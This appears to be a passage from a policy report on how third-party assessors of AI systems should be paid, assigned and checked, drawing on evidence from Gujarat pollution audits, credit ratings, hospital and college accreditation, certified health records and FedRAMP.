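The accuracy bonus may have had a separate effect. When it began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at factories under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other factories. But every auditor under the new system became eligible at the same time, so another change that year could have caused the rise. Under the old system, auditors also reported more accurately after a second team had visited one of their clients, which suggests that checks have some effect even when the client chooses and pays the auditor.

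The experiment is therefore strong evidence against letting clients choose and pay assessors whom nobody checks, but weaker evidence against client payment combined with frequent checks. It also casts doubt on Hadfield and Clark's expectation that the risk of losing a licence will stop private regulators from competing on leniency. Gujarat's auditors could already lose their certification, but this did not deter them from being lenient, probably because they did not expect to be caught.

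Gujarat's auditors measured defined quantities against fixed limits, and a second team could easily repeat the work. AI assessors will often have to make judgments, such as whether a chatbot's advice is safe enough. The incentive to be lenient would be much the same as in Gujarat, but leniency would be harder to detect because an assessor could be lenient in many of these judgments without reporting anything provably false.

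India has since adopted one part of the reform nationally. Rules issued in August 2025 by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require registered auditors to be randomly assigned to projects, and bar them from reviewing their own earlier work or accepting gifts from the parties they audit. But the rules leave the amount of the audit fee, and how it is paid, to later government guidelines. If companies still negotiate the fee, auditors may again have too little money to do the job properly. The rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's roles, which seems to conflict with random assignment.

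### Competition for vehicle tests and credit ratings

Evidence from vehicle emissions testing suggests that competition makes inspectors more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 28 million tests at more than 11,000 US testing stations. Stations with more competitors nearby passed a considerably larger share of vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed.

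The study was observational, so stations with many competitors may have differed in other ways. But the loss of customers after a failed test is what the theory predicts. Bennett and colleagues also found that new stations used leniency to win business in markets where rules restricted prices. A government that fixed assessors' fees but let developers choose among them could have the same problem, because leniency would be one of the few ways left for them to compete.

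Credit ratings show a similar pattern among sophisticated professionals. A company that issues bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Because the companies were the same, differences between them cannot easily explain the result.

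A second study, by Griffin and Tang (2011), compared two teams at one agency that rated complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings judged the risk more accurately than the more commercially minded team that issued them, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency evidently had staff who could judge the risk better, but its original ratings did not fully reflect their view.

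Kalkar and colleagues draw the same lesson for AI from the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that did not get a top rating for its mortgage securities from one agency could go to another, and investors relied on the ratings until the housing market collapsed. Government recognition and the need to protect their reputations were not enough to keep the agencies' ratings accurate.

### Medicare's restrictions on consulting

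Medicare has addressed consulting and personal ties but still lets accreditors charge the providers they inspect. Four of the nine approved accreditors sell consulting, which typically includes explaining the standards, reviewing a hospital's policies and carrying out a mock inspection. In September 2017 a Wall Street Journal article raised concerns that accreditors' consulting might conflict with their inspections, and in December 2018 CMS asked the public whether the two were compatible.

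The 128 responses were split roughly in half. Accreditors and facilities that used the consulting mostly saw no conflict. They argued that:

- the advice helped hospitals to understand complicated rules and improve care;
- accreditors earned little from it and gained nothing from a client's success in the survey;
- internal "firewalls", which stop consultants and surveyors from sharing information, were enough to keep the two services apart.

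Some also said that CMS already had a firewall policy for accreditors, but CMS replied that it had none.

The other half, made up of individuals, provider associations, medical advocacy groups and one accreditor, argued that an accreditor paid by the same hospital for both accreditation and consulting had an obvious interest in keeping it accredited and satisfied. Some feared that accreditors would overlook deficiencies to make their consulting look effective, and others feared that they would exaggerate deficiencies to sell more consulting. Several wanted CMS to ban accreditors from selling consulting to the facilities they accredit.

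When CMS proposed restrictions in 2024, one commenter objected that surveyors behind a firewall do not know what the consultants worked on, so the consulting cannot bias their findings. CMS answered that the conflict might affect the accreditation decision instead of the details of the survey. This is reasonable, because the managers who make or influence that decision may know which hospitals are valuable clients even if the surveyors do not. But CMS presented no data showing that consulting clients received easier surveys, and it said it had seen no evidence that larger providers that bought consulting consistently did better in surveys than smaller ones that did not.

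The final rule of June 2026 restricts consulting by accreditors but does not ban it. According to CMS, from June 2027 an accreditor may not sell the restricted services to a facility before its first accreditation survey, or in the 12 months before each later one. Most facilities are surveyed on a three-year cycle, so they can still buy advice from their own accreditor in the first two years of each cycle. They can also buy it at any time from an independent consultant or from an accreditor that does not inspect them.

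The final restrictions are narrower than the proposal, which treated almost any education sold for a fee as consulting. CMS added a definition of consulting based on a commenter's suggestion. The suggested definition covered mock surveys and help with correcting deficiencies or preparing for a particular survey, but excluded general information about the standards and the survey process. The restrictions apply to individual hospitals, so an accreditor that inspects one hospital in a chain can still advise another that it does not inspect.

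The timing of the ban does more to limit coaching for the inspection than to remove the accreditor's financial incentive to be lenient. CMS hopes that hospitals will use early advice to make lasting changes instead of quick repairs just before an inspection. But an accreditor that sells advice in the first two years still has a reason to please the client in the third, because it can sell more advice after the inspection. CMS separates roles more strictly in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. An organisation may not review the quality of a managed care plan for a state if it has accredited that plan within the previous three years.

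The rule also covers surveyors' personal conflicts of interest. CMS had recently found two cases in which a surveyor also worked for a facility that the accreditor inspected. In one, the surveyor had an administrative job at a rehabilitation facility, and the accreditor had not told CMS. Once the rule takes effect in June 2027, accreditors that apply for approval must submit policies on specific conflicts, including outside jobs, investments, consulting and the interests of close relatives. CMS had proposed that accreditors also send it a declaration from every surveyor each year, but the final rule only requires them to keep the declarations and provide them on request and when they apply for approval.

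If the fee makes accreditors lenient, the new restrictions will not help much, because hospitals will still choose and pay their accreditors. CMS describes an accreditor's business model as "geared toward retention of its accredited providers and suppliers". That description applies equally to the five accreditors that sell no consulting and the four that do.

### Who pays AI assessors now

California's SB 813 similarly lets an independent verification organisation (IVO) accept payment at market rates from the party it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This condition stops a developer from paying for a pass, but the developer can still hire a different IVO next year, so an IVO that wants repeat business still has a reason to be lenient.

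The reference to market rates may not help much either. It should make a bribe harder to disguise as an unusually high fee, but in Gujarat the market rate was too low to pay for a proper audit. If developers mainly want a pass, competition could push down the price of AI assessments in the same way. The state agency that designates IVOs could check for this by comparing their fees with the cost of the tests they say they run.

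Outside evaluation at the most advanced AI companies still depends largely on the company's cooperation. Kalkar and colleagues describe two common arrangements, in which a company either agrees to an evaluation or commissions and pays for one. An evaluator that charges nothing does not depend on fees, but it may still need the company's permission to test the next model, and publishing harsh findings could put that permission at risk.

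In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. Anthropic then worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. Better access could make evaluations much more thorough, but Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings already threaten the evaluators' independence. They also worry that evaluation on the companies' terms will come to seem normal.

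### A pooled fund with assigned assessors

Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies should pay for assessments but have no say in who carries them out. A law would require companies to pay fees in advance into a common fund, on a sliding scale based on factors such as the complexity of the assessment. Frontier developers would pay first, and companies that use AI would contribute as the market grew. A fund administrator would choose and pay an IVO for each assessment. Neither the IVOs nor the companies could help govern the fund.

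To win an assignment, an IVO would submit an evaluation plan. An independent committee would first check the IVO's expertise, methods, staffing and security, then compare prices only among the plans that met the requirements. If several IVOs qualified, the committee could rotate the work or hold a competition. A developer could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the necessary skills, but could not pick a replacement.

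IVOs would be paid as they reached agreed stages, such as collecting the data or delivering the final assessment. They could not earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures, because a reward for each failure would encourage assessors to invent them. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto.

The proposal would therefore include most of what worked in Gujarat, namely assignment by an outsider, payment from a central pool and independent checks. It has no direct bonus for accuracy, but the committee would consider earlier quality reviews when assigning new work. The main difference is that Gujarat's researchers assigned auditors at random, while the committee would use its judgment. This should match assessors to systems better, but it also gives companies and IVOs a reason to lobby the committee.

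The existing models that Kalkar and colleagues cite show that a government can make an industry pay for its own oversight. US public companies must pay fees to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises their auditors. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. But the public companies' fees pay for supervision of the auditors, not for the audits, and the drug companies' fees go to a government agency.

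A closer precedent is the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which can appoint an outside expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay. But it can also let the firm appoint the expert, and it uses these reviews to look into particular concerns, not for routine approval. When Duflo and colleagues published their experiment in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly in every market they knew of. The designers of a pooled fund for AI would therefore have few established examples to copy.

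### Cost, delay and the incentive to do good work

Assigned assessors would probably cost more than assessors chosen by developers. In Gujarat, the fixed fee of 45,000 rupees was nearly twice the average of 24,000 that factories under the old system reported paying. But the cheaper audits were often worthless, so this comparison overstates the extra cost of a real audit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory, counting the additional monitoring but only part of the cost of reducing pollution, and produced benefits of about $7,300. They warn that these figures rely on strong assumptions.

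The benefits of AI assessment are harder to value, and a fund would also have to pay for committees, appeals and financial audits. Developers would probably pass some of the expense on to the hospitals and businesses that buy their products. This is a good reason to limit compulsory assessment to high-risk uses. It is a weak reason to let developers choose their assessors, because a cheap assessment that passes faulty systems is poor value for a deployer that has to rely on it.

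Delay is a stronger objection. Under an accredited-only rule, a developer could not sell its product until the fund had found an assessor and the assessor had finished. The Gujarat results are somewhat reassuring, since more auditors volunteered than the new system needed and factories submitted reports at about the same rate under both systems. But those audits were routine, and assigning auditors at random was quick. Inviting plans and comparing bids for every AI system could take much longer, especially if few IVOs had the necessary skills.

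The fund could avoid some of this delay by approving a list of IVOs for each type of system in advance and choosing from it by lot. It could keep bidding for unusual or especially dangerous systems. An assessor that had to learn the system from scratch with every new version would also be slow. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when a client takes a lot of work to understand. A longer assignment would give the assessor more time to become friendly with the developer, but the developer still could not dismiss it for an unfavourable report.

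Critics could also object, with some justification, that assessors would have less reason to do good work if they did not have to attract clients. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more in Gujarat's old market. But this reward was too weak to keep most reports honest. Competition for clients improves assessments only to the extent that clients want accurate ones, and a developer that needs a pass to enter the market may not want one.

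A fund can reward accuracy directly, as Gujarat did when it paid the most accurate half of auditors 50 percent more than the least accurate quarter. For AI, the approving authority could measure accuracy by retesting some systems or by submitting systems with planted faults, then give the most accurate assessors more work or higher fees. The fund would need these checks because an assessor with guaranteed work and a fixed fee could otherwise earn the most by testing as little as possible.

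## Do accredited organisations get better results?

Patients at privately accredited US hospitals do about as well as patients at hospitals that state agencies inspect. Researchers disagree about whether accreditation is better than no inspection. In US higher education, accreditors were on average no more likely to sanction colleges with poor student outcomes than colleges with good ones.

If accredited AI systems performed no better than others, an accredited-only rule would limit deployers' choice and raise their costs without protecting anyone.

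### Private accreditation compared with state inspection

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 hospitals that private accreditors had passed with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected. It covered 4.2 million admissions of Medicare patients aged 65 and over in 2014, for 15 common medical conditions, such as pneumonia, and six types of surgery, such as hip replacement.

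Lam and colleagues counted deaths within 30 days of admission and unplanned readmissions within 30 days of discharge. They adjusted for patients' age, sex, other illnesses and Medicaid eligibility, and for each hospital's size, teaching status, ownership and location. They measured patient experience using hospitals' one-to-five-star ratings from a national survey.

| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
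|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | −0.4 points (−0.8 to −0.1) |
| Deaths, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.0 points (−0.3 to 0.3) |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% | −0.8 points (−1.3 to −0.4) |
| Readmissions, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% | +0.3 points (−1.2 to 1.6) |
| Patient experience, in stars | 3.17 | 3.35 | −0.18 (−0.28 to −0.08) |

Accredited hospitals had significantly fewer readmissions for medical conditions but significantly worse scores for patient experience. The difference in medical deaths had a P value of 0.03, which missed the threshold of 0.0125 that Lam and colleagues had set in advance. They used a stricter threshold than the usual 0.05 because they were making four main comparisons and one of them might look significant by chance. They concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality. That is a little too strong,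 since their best estimate was a small reduction and the confidence interval includes larger ones.

The choice of accreditor also made little difference. Death and readmission rates were similar at the 2,847 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and the 490 accredited by its competitors. *Association between hospital accrediting agencies and hospital outcomes of care* (Kato and Zikos, 2022) compared deaths and infections at hospitals accredited by three different agencies. After adjusting for hospital characteristics, it found only one link between accreditor and outcome, a higher death rate from chronic lung disease at hospitals accredited by DNV, a smaller rival of the Joint Commission.

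State surveyors had inspected the comparison hospitals in Lam and colleagues' study, so it compares private inspection with public inspection. It cannot show whether either kind saves lives compared with no inspection. A summary of the study on PSNet, a federal patient-safety website, suggests that the two may have become similar in their methods and effectiveness.

Most AI systems face no outside inspection, so these results do not show that an accredited-only rule would fail. They are more relevant to the choice between private and public assessors, and they give little reason to prefer either.

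### The Joint Commission's reply

Porter's *Biased Against Accredited Hospitals?* reports the Joint Commission's formal response to the study. Its president, Mark Chassin, and a colleague, David Baker, argued that the study was biased against accredited hospitals because it compared "two radically different groups of hospitals". About 93 percent of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, while about two-thirds of the accredited ones had more. Large hospitals tend to treat sicker patients, and Baker and Chassin said the study had not adjusted for how ill patients were.

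This objection has some merit. Lam and colleagues adjusted for hospital size and patients' other illnesses, but billing records show that a patient has pneumonia, not how severe it is. If accredited hospitals admitted sicker patients, the study would have understated the benefit of accreditation. However, Lam and colleagues also point out that hospitals that choose to pay for accreditation probably have more money to spend on care, which would make accreditation look more effective than it is. The study cannot show which bias was larger. Comparing small hospitals separately would have helped, and was feasible because 1,216 accredited and 987 state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds.

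Baker and Chassin's objection to the surgical results is stronger. More than 80 percent of surgical cases at the state-inspected hospitals were hip replacements, after which fewer than 1 percent of patients died. The equal death rates are therefore weak evidence about riskier operations, such as heart bypasses, which small hospitals rarely perform.

Baker and Chassin also applied the study's differences to about 3 million medical admissions, and calculated that patients at Joint Commission hospitals had 12,000 fewer deaths and 24,000 fewer readmissions. With the study's confidence interval, the same calculation gives between 3,000 and 24,000 fewer deaths. It also assumes that accreditation caused the whole difference, which is inconsistent with their argument that the two groups were too different to compare.

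### The count of 170 studies

The Joint Commission also reviewed the wider literature. Pellegrini (2019) reports the results in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, a column for the American College of Surgeons, one of the Commission's founders. Of 170 published articles with a statistical analysis, 135 (79 percent) favoured accreditation or certification, 22 were neutral, nine had mixed results and four were negative.

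The count is weaker evidence than it appears, partly because many studies of accreditation do not measure patients' health. Lam and colleagues note that much of the research on hospitals concerns structures and processes of care, many of which the Joint Commission emphasises and assesses. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011), for example, used 16 measures of care for common diseases. Accredited hospitals scored better in 2008 and had improved more since 2004. This result favours accreditation, but it could mean only that hospitals do more of what their accreditor checks. Most of the researchers worked for the Joint Commission.

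Selection could also inflate the count of favourable studies. If well-run hospitals are more likely to seek accreditation, many studies will find that accredited hospitals are better even if accreditation does nothing, and adding up those studies won't remove the bias they share.

Publication bias is another possibility, because studies that find no effect may interest researchers and journals less. Suppose researchers had carried out 270 studies and only half had favoured accreditation. If 100 of the others had never been published, the published record would show 135 favourable results out of 170, as the Joint Commission found. There is no evidence of publication bias on that scale, but a simple count of studies cannot rule it out. Such a count also gives a small study of one hospital the same weight as a national one.

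### What systematic reviews have found

Reviews that assess patients' health separately are less favourable than the Joint Commission's count, though still positive overall. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021) found 24 studies of clinical outcomes. Fifteen reported a positive effect and five reported no effect. No study found an overall negative effect. But the studies that linked accreditation to lower mortality covered only two programmes, the Joint Commission's and Denmark's.

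Several of those studies compared hospitals by how closely they complied with the standards. In Denmark, according to Lam and colleagues, fully accredited hospitals had lower mortality and shorter stays than partially accredited ones, but no fewer readmissions. How well an organisation meets a standard may therefore be more informative than whether it passes. An AI assessor that published detailed scores would give deployers more information than one that published only a list of accredited systems.

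*Hospital accreditation* (Lewis and Hinchcliff, 2023) brought together 33 earlier reviews and described the evidence of an effect as still contested. The review *Impact of joint commission international accreditation on occupational health and patient safety* (2025) found 536 records, including duplicates, but included only 14 studies. Two of the 16 initially selected were dropped for problems such as poor quality and unclear descriptions of what had changed.

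One of the 14 studies used an interrupted time series, which measures results repeatedly before and after a change. It tracked patient safety for one year before accreditation and three years after. This design is better than comparing accredited and unaccredited hospitals at a single moment, because it can show whether results were already improving. But something else may have changed at the same time as accreditation, so the best versions also track a control group.

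*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024), a study with a control group, found no significant overall improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety after accreditation. One type of bloodstream infection became less common, but deaths in hospital rose. The researchers suggest that accredited hospitals may have started to receive sicker patients, but they doubt that this fully explains the rise because deaths from heart attacks also increased.

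Accreditation may improve results in some places, but the evidence does not support expecting a large improvement. Effects also vary between programmes around the average, and an AI regime could be better or worse than the hospital programmes studied.

### What happens while the inspectors are there

Hospitals seem to provide safer care during an accreditation inspection. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, analysed Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals from three weeks before to three weeks after Joint Commission surveys conducted between 2008 and 2012. Patients admitted during a survey were significantly less likely to die within 30 days than those admitted in the surrounding weeks. Mortality returned to its earlier level after the survey week.

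This study compares different weeks at the same hospitals, so differences between hospitals in size or wealth cannot easily explain the result. Patients could not have timed their admissions around an unannounced survey, though a hospital might have postponed some risky cases after the surveyors arrived. The most likely explanation is that staff were more careful while surveyors were in the building.

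The finding suggests that closer attention to care can save lives, but that the improvement did not last beyond the surveys. Accreditors may wait up to 36 months between surveys, so a hospital that improves only for the survey week does so for less than 1 percent of the time. Such a brief effect would barely change the annual death rates that Lam and colleagues compared.

It also means surveyors see better care than patients usually receive. A developer could similarly tighten a system's filters or have extra staff review its outputs during an assessment. To guard against this, an assessor could examine a random sample of usage records from before the developer knew about the assessment.

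### College accreditors and weak student outcomes

US colleges must be accredited before their students can receive federal aid, which came to more than $136 billion in fiscal 2013. GAO's *Higher Education* (2014) examined whether accreditors sanctioned colleges with weak results. Between October 2009 and March 2014, accreditors sanctioned 621 colleges (about 8 percent of the total) and ended the accreditation of 66 (about 1 percent).

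GAO combined several measures, including graduation, dropout and loan default rates, into a single score. Colleges scoring in the bottom quarter were, on average, no more likely to lose accreditation or go on probation than those in the top quarter. Accreditors were more likely to act against colleges with weak finances.

The average combines two types of accreditor that behaved differently. Regional accreditors, which mostly covered public and non-profit colleges, sanctioned colleges with weak outcomes more often than those with better outcomes, but national accreditors, whose members were mostly for-profit, did not. This is surprising because national accreditors often set numerical targets for student outcomes, while regional ones typically let colleges define their own. Such targets apparently have little effect if the accreditor does not enforce them.

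Accreditors had some reasonable explanations. Federal graduation rates left out part-time and returning students, so they were a poor measure of many community colleges. An accreditor might also help a struggling college improve its teaching instead of sanctioning it. But students and the government relied on accreditation as a sign of quality, and they could not tell from it which colleges were struggling.

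GAO repeated its finding in 2019, and newer data are consistent with it. College 101's *Report on Oversight of College Academic Quality by Higher Education Accreditors* covers accreditors' actions from 2012 to 2021. Fewer than 3 percent of those actions concerned poor outcomes or low-quality programmes, according to the think tank FREOPP's *Accreditors rarely enforce student outcomes standards at colleges*, whose author once did paid work for College 101. Of 1,146 colleges with graduation rates below 40 percent, accreditors disciplined 83 over quality.

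Collecting and publishing more data has done little to improve student outcomes at accredited colleges. Ithaka S+R's *Understanding the Impact of Data-Driven Accreditor Practices on Student Outcomes* (2026) studied the seven formerly regional accreditors between 2014 and 2023, as they introduced public dashboards, comparisons with similar colleges and other uses of outcome data. Retention rose and loan defaults fell modestly at four-year colleges, but the gains were short-lived. There was some evidence of higher graduation rates at two-year colleges. Accreditors that adopted several of these practices did not get better results than those that adopted one.

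In a draft rule published in the Federal Register in August 2026, the federal Education Department said many accreditors were failing as authorities on quality. The draft required accreditors to set minimum expectations for educational and employment outcomes "as appropriate", according to a summary by Penn Hill Group (2026), a government-relations firm. Spitalniak (2026) reports in *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* that the department made no substantive changes in the final rule of October 2026. The rule takes effect in July 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether requiring minimum outcomes works better. Its effect will depend largely on how accreditors interpret "as appropriate".

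### Why a pass may not lead to better results

Many standards measure an organisation's structures and processes instead of its results. Lam and colleagues suggest that accreditation may have little effect on patients for this reason. The Joint Commission has moved some way towards this view. In June 2025 it announced that it was removing 714 requirements from its hospital programme, on top of 400 it had cut earlier (Joint Commission, 2025). Its affiliate, the National Quality Forum, was also introducing certifications based on outcomes in four areas, including maternity care and hip and knee surgery.

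Outcomes are sometimes hard to measure, though. Experts told GAO that academic quality is hard to judge in fields without something like a licensing exam. Some uses of AI have a similar problem. A hospital can eventually check whether a system missed a tumour, but an employer seldom learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

Accreditation is also less informative when nearly every system passes. Suppose 99 of 100 AI systems pass, with an average error rate of 10 percent, and the one that fails has an error rate of 30 percent. Banning it would reduce the average error rate only from 10.2 to 10 percent. The ban could still be worthwhile for people who would have been subject to that system, but a pass would not help a deployer choose among the other 99. The threat of failure might also have led developers to improve their systems before the assessment, a benefit that comparing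 passing and failing systems would not reveal.

Finally, accreditation may have a real effect that is too small for most studies to detect. A standard formula gives the number of cases that researchers need in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent threshold:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of bad outcomes in the two groups. To detect a fall in mortality from 10.6 to 10.2 percent, researchers would need about 91,000 patients in each group. They would need more in practice, because patients at the same hospital are affected by the same strengths and weaknesses in its care. If accreditation cut a diagnostic system's serious error rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, they would need about 11,000 cases in each group to detect it, and a single clinic might take years to see that many.

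A fall of 0.4 percentage points in mortality is small, but it would save one patient in every 250. Whether an effect of this size justifies the cost of accreditation depends on how many people a system affects and how badly it can harm them. This is another reason to limit an accredited-only rule to high-risk uses.

### The outcome data an AI regime would need

The effects of an accredited-only rule would be hard to measure, because once it took effect there would be no lawful unaccredited systems to compare with accredited ones. The government should therefore start collecting data on results at least a year before the rule begins. It could then introduce the rule region by region, ideally in random order. If results improved first in the regions that adopted it first, accreditation would be the likely cause.

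Deployers would need to report:

- which version of the system they used, and when it was accredited;
- how many cases it handled, including those that went well;
- how often it caused a harm defined in advance, such as a missed cancer or a wrongly refused benefit;
- how difficult the cases were.

The data would need to include the number of cases each system handled, or a widely used system would look dangerous merely because it generated more complaints. They would also need to include a measure of difficulty, because developers could otherwise object, as the Joint Commission did, that their systems handled harder cases. A public body or independent researchers should analyse the data, since assessors have an interest in showing that their work is effective.

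Assessors should also have to report the scores behind each pass. If systems with high scores did no better in use than systems that barely passed, the standard would probably be measuring the wrong things, and the approving authority could revise it.

The AI programmes in US health care have had little time to build such a record. The Joint Commission's certification covers only how a hospital governs AI, so it does not show that patients do better. URAC's programme had too few participants in its first months for a useful comparison. Connecticut's pilot may be a better place to start comparing results, because it will assess the systems themselves and leave unassessed ones on the market. Developers that volunteer may already have better products, so the state would need to record how those products performed before and after assessment.

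## What happened when buyers could use only certified products

Rules limiting buyers to certified products have often had little effect on what buyers use, mainly because governments did not check compliance. In 2019, US federal agencies admitted to using nearly 250 cloud services that lacked a mandatory security authorisation. Few employers have published the bias audits that New York City requires for automated hiring tools. Compliance has been better where buyers had money at stake, but certification has also been slow and expensive, and some certified products did not meet the requirements.

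Each of the five schemes below restricts or penalises the buyer and concerns a product, as an accredited-only AI rule would.

| Scheme | Restriction on the buyer | Assessor | Who pays the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified health records | No federal incentive payment without certified software | A certifier approved by the federal health department | The software developer |
| FedRAMP | Federal agencies must use authorised cloud services | A private assessor, followed by government review | The cloud provider |
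| FIPS 140 | Federal agencies must use validated encryption modules for sensitive data | An accredited laboratory, followed by government review | The module's developer |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers may not use a hiring tool without a recent bias audit | An independent auditor, who needs no official approval | The employer or the tool's supplier |
| Workplace electrical equipment | Employers must use approved equipment | A laboratory recognised by the federal government | The manufacturer |

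### Certified health records

A 2009 law offered payments to US hospitals and doctors that adopted certified electronic health records and used them in specified ways. Medicare later reduced its payments to those that did not. Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (2017) calls these incentives "financial carrots and sticks". To be certified, software had to pass an independent certifier's tests, and its developer had to declare that it met the government's criteria.

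Hospitals' adoption of electronic health records rose quickly. *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Adler-Milstein and Jha, 2017) compared hospitals that could receive the payments with hospitals that could not. Among eligible hospitals, the yearly increase in adoption went from 3.2 percentage points before the programme to 14.2 points once it began. Among ineligible hospitals, it went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The programme therefore seems to have added about 8 points a year.

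This is good evidence that subsidies speed up adoption, but weak evidence about the effect of restricting buyers to certified products, because the government paid hospitals to buy something that most of them lacked. Without a subsidy, a rule requiring deployers to use only accredited AI would raise their costs and probably slow adoption.

Certification also did not ensure that developers had met every requirement. One rule required them to state how they had designed the software around the needs of its users. *Electronic Health Record Vendor Adherence to Usability Certification Requirements and Testing Standards* (Ratwani and colleagues, 2015) examined the reports of 41 developers with certified products. Fourteen had not stated their design process, and 26 had tested the software with fewer than the recommended 15 people. Only nine had tested it with at least 15 people who had clinical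 backgrounds. A missing statement is one of the easiest faults for a certifier to notice, so these omissions cast doubt on how carefully certifiers checked requirements that were harder to verify. A poor report does not prove, however, that the software was hard to use.

In 2017 eClinicalWorks, one of the largest suppliers of electronic health records software, settled claims that it had deceived its certifier. To pass the certification test, the software was supposed to retrieve standardised drug codes from a complete database. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the company instead typed the 16 codes needed for the test into the program. The government also alleged that the software kept inaccurate logs of what users did and, in some situations, did not reliably check for dangerous interactions between drugs.

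The company, three founders and three employees agreed to pay a total of $155 million in a settlement with no finding of liability. The case began with a whistleblower, a software technician who had worked for New York City, rather than with the certifier.

If the allegation is true, the certifier could have exposed the trick by asking for a seventeenth drug code. AI assessors face a similar problem, because a developer that knows the test questions can adjust its system to answer them. Assessors would need to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

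The software also allegedly failed to meet the requirements for transferring patient data to another supplier's product, which made it harder for customers to leave. Under a five-year agreement with the health department's inspector general, eClinicalWorks had to give customers free updates and, if they asked, move their data to a competitor without penalty. An AI rule could require developers to offer such transfers from the start, since a deployer whose system loses accreditation will need to switch.

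### Federal cloud services

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is closer to a rule that buyers may use only accredited products, because it binds the buyer directly. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) created it in 2011, and the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it. In the traditional process, a cloud provider hires a private assessor to test its service against federal security requirements. An agency that wants the service sponsors the application, reviews the results and authorises its own use. The FedRAMP office then checks the documents and adds the service to a public list so other agencies can reuse the work.

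Agencies had until mid-2014 to bring their existing cloud services into FedRAMP, but GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) found that 15 of 24 major agencies did not always use the programme. One of the 15 was using 90 unauthorised services and the other 14 were using 157 between them, according to Nextgov's *Audit* (2019).

GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found that nine agencies, including the GSA itself, still reported using unauthorised services in the first quarter of fiscal 2023. The true number may have been higher, because the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs were not among the nine but told GAO that they had used unauthorised services, though perhaps at another time. They said that some of these services met specific needs and that others predated FedRAMP.

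The main weakness was enforcement. In 2019 GAO found that OMB neither collected data on how fully agencies used FedRAMP nor imposed consequences on those that fell short, according to Route Fifty's *FedRAMP use grows, but not enough, GAO says* (2019). GAO recommended that year that OMB set up a monitoring process, but OMB had not fully done so by January 2024.

FedRAMP became a normal part of federal purchasing. The 24 agencies' use of its authorisations rose from 390 in June 2017 to 1,478 in April 2023. But these figures leave out unauthorised services, so they don't show what share of the agencies' cloud use complied with the rule.

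#### Cost and the difficulty of finding a sponsor

GAO asked 13 cloud providers what authorisation had cost them. Eight gave estimates, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.55 million. The figures are hard to compare because one provider's $367,000 covered only its assessor, while a small business's $3 million also covered staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. Agencies mostly spent between $69,000 and $400,000 on each service they sponsored. As of February 2025, according to GAO, OMB had still not told agencies how to track these costs, so nobody can say reliably whether reforms have reduced them.

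These costs favour large suppliers, because much of the work is the same regardless of how many customers a product has. A $1.5 million bill is 0.3 percent of a company's government sales if those sales are $500 million, but 30 percent if they are $5 million. All three small businesses in GAO's sample said that changing their services to meet the requirements was expensive and slow.

Four providers, two of them small businesses, also had trouble finding a sponsor. Agencies wanted to use their services but, understandably, did not want to pay for the review, since the first agency does much of the work and later ones benefit from it. GAO's sample probably understates the problem because it included only providers that had obtained an authorisation, not companies that had given up or never applied.

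An AI regime could avoid this obstacle by letting any developer apply directly to an assessor. The fixed cost would remain, so the authority might also need to subsidise small developers or charge them lower fees.

#### Faster authorisation

FedRAMP reported that the average time to authorisation had fallen from 24 months to 12 by 2019. Secureframe, which sells compliance software, later estimated that the traditional process usually took 12 to 18 months. During that time the supplier earns little or no federal revenue from the product, which a large company can bear more easily than a start-up.

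The programme has since become much faster. FedRAMP (2025) said it had cleared its backlog and cut its final review to less than 30 days, although that is only the last step. GSA (2025) reported that the programme completed 114 authorisations in fiscal 2025 by July, more than twice as many as in all of fiscal 2024. A new process, FedRAMP 20x, replaces much of the written description of a service's security with measurable indicators. Secureframe reported an average of five weeks under 20x as of July 2025, when the process was still a small pilot.

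FedRAMP opened 20x to all providers in the summer of 2026. According to its *Propelling Change* (2026), the new rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, and FedRAMP will accept no new applications under the traditional process after 11 June 2027. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects existing traditional authorisations to end by the end of 2028 (*Time for a Change*, 2026).

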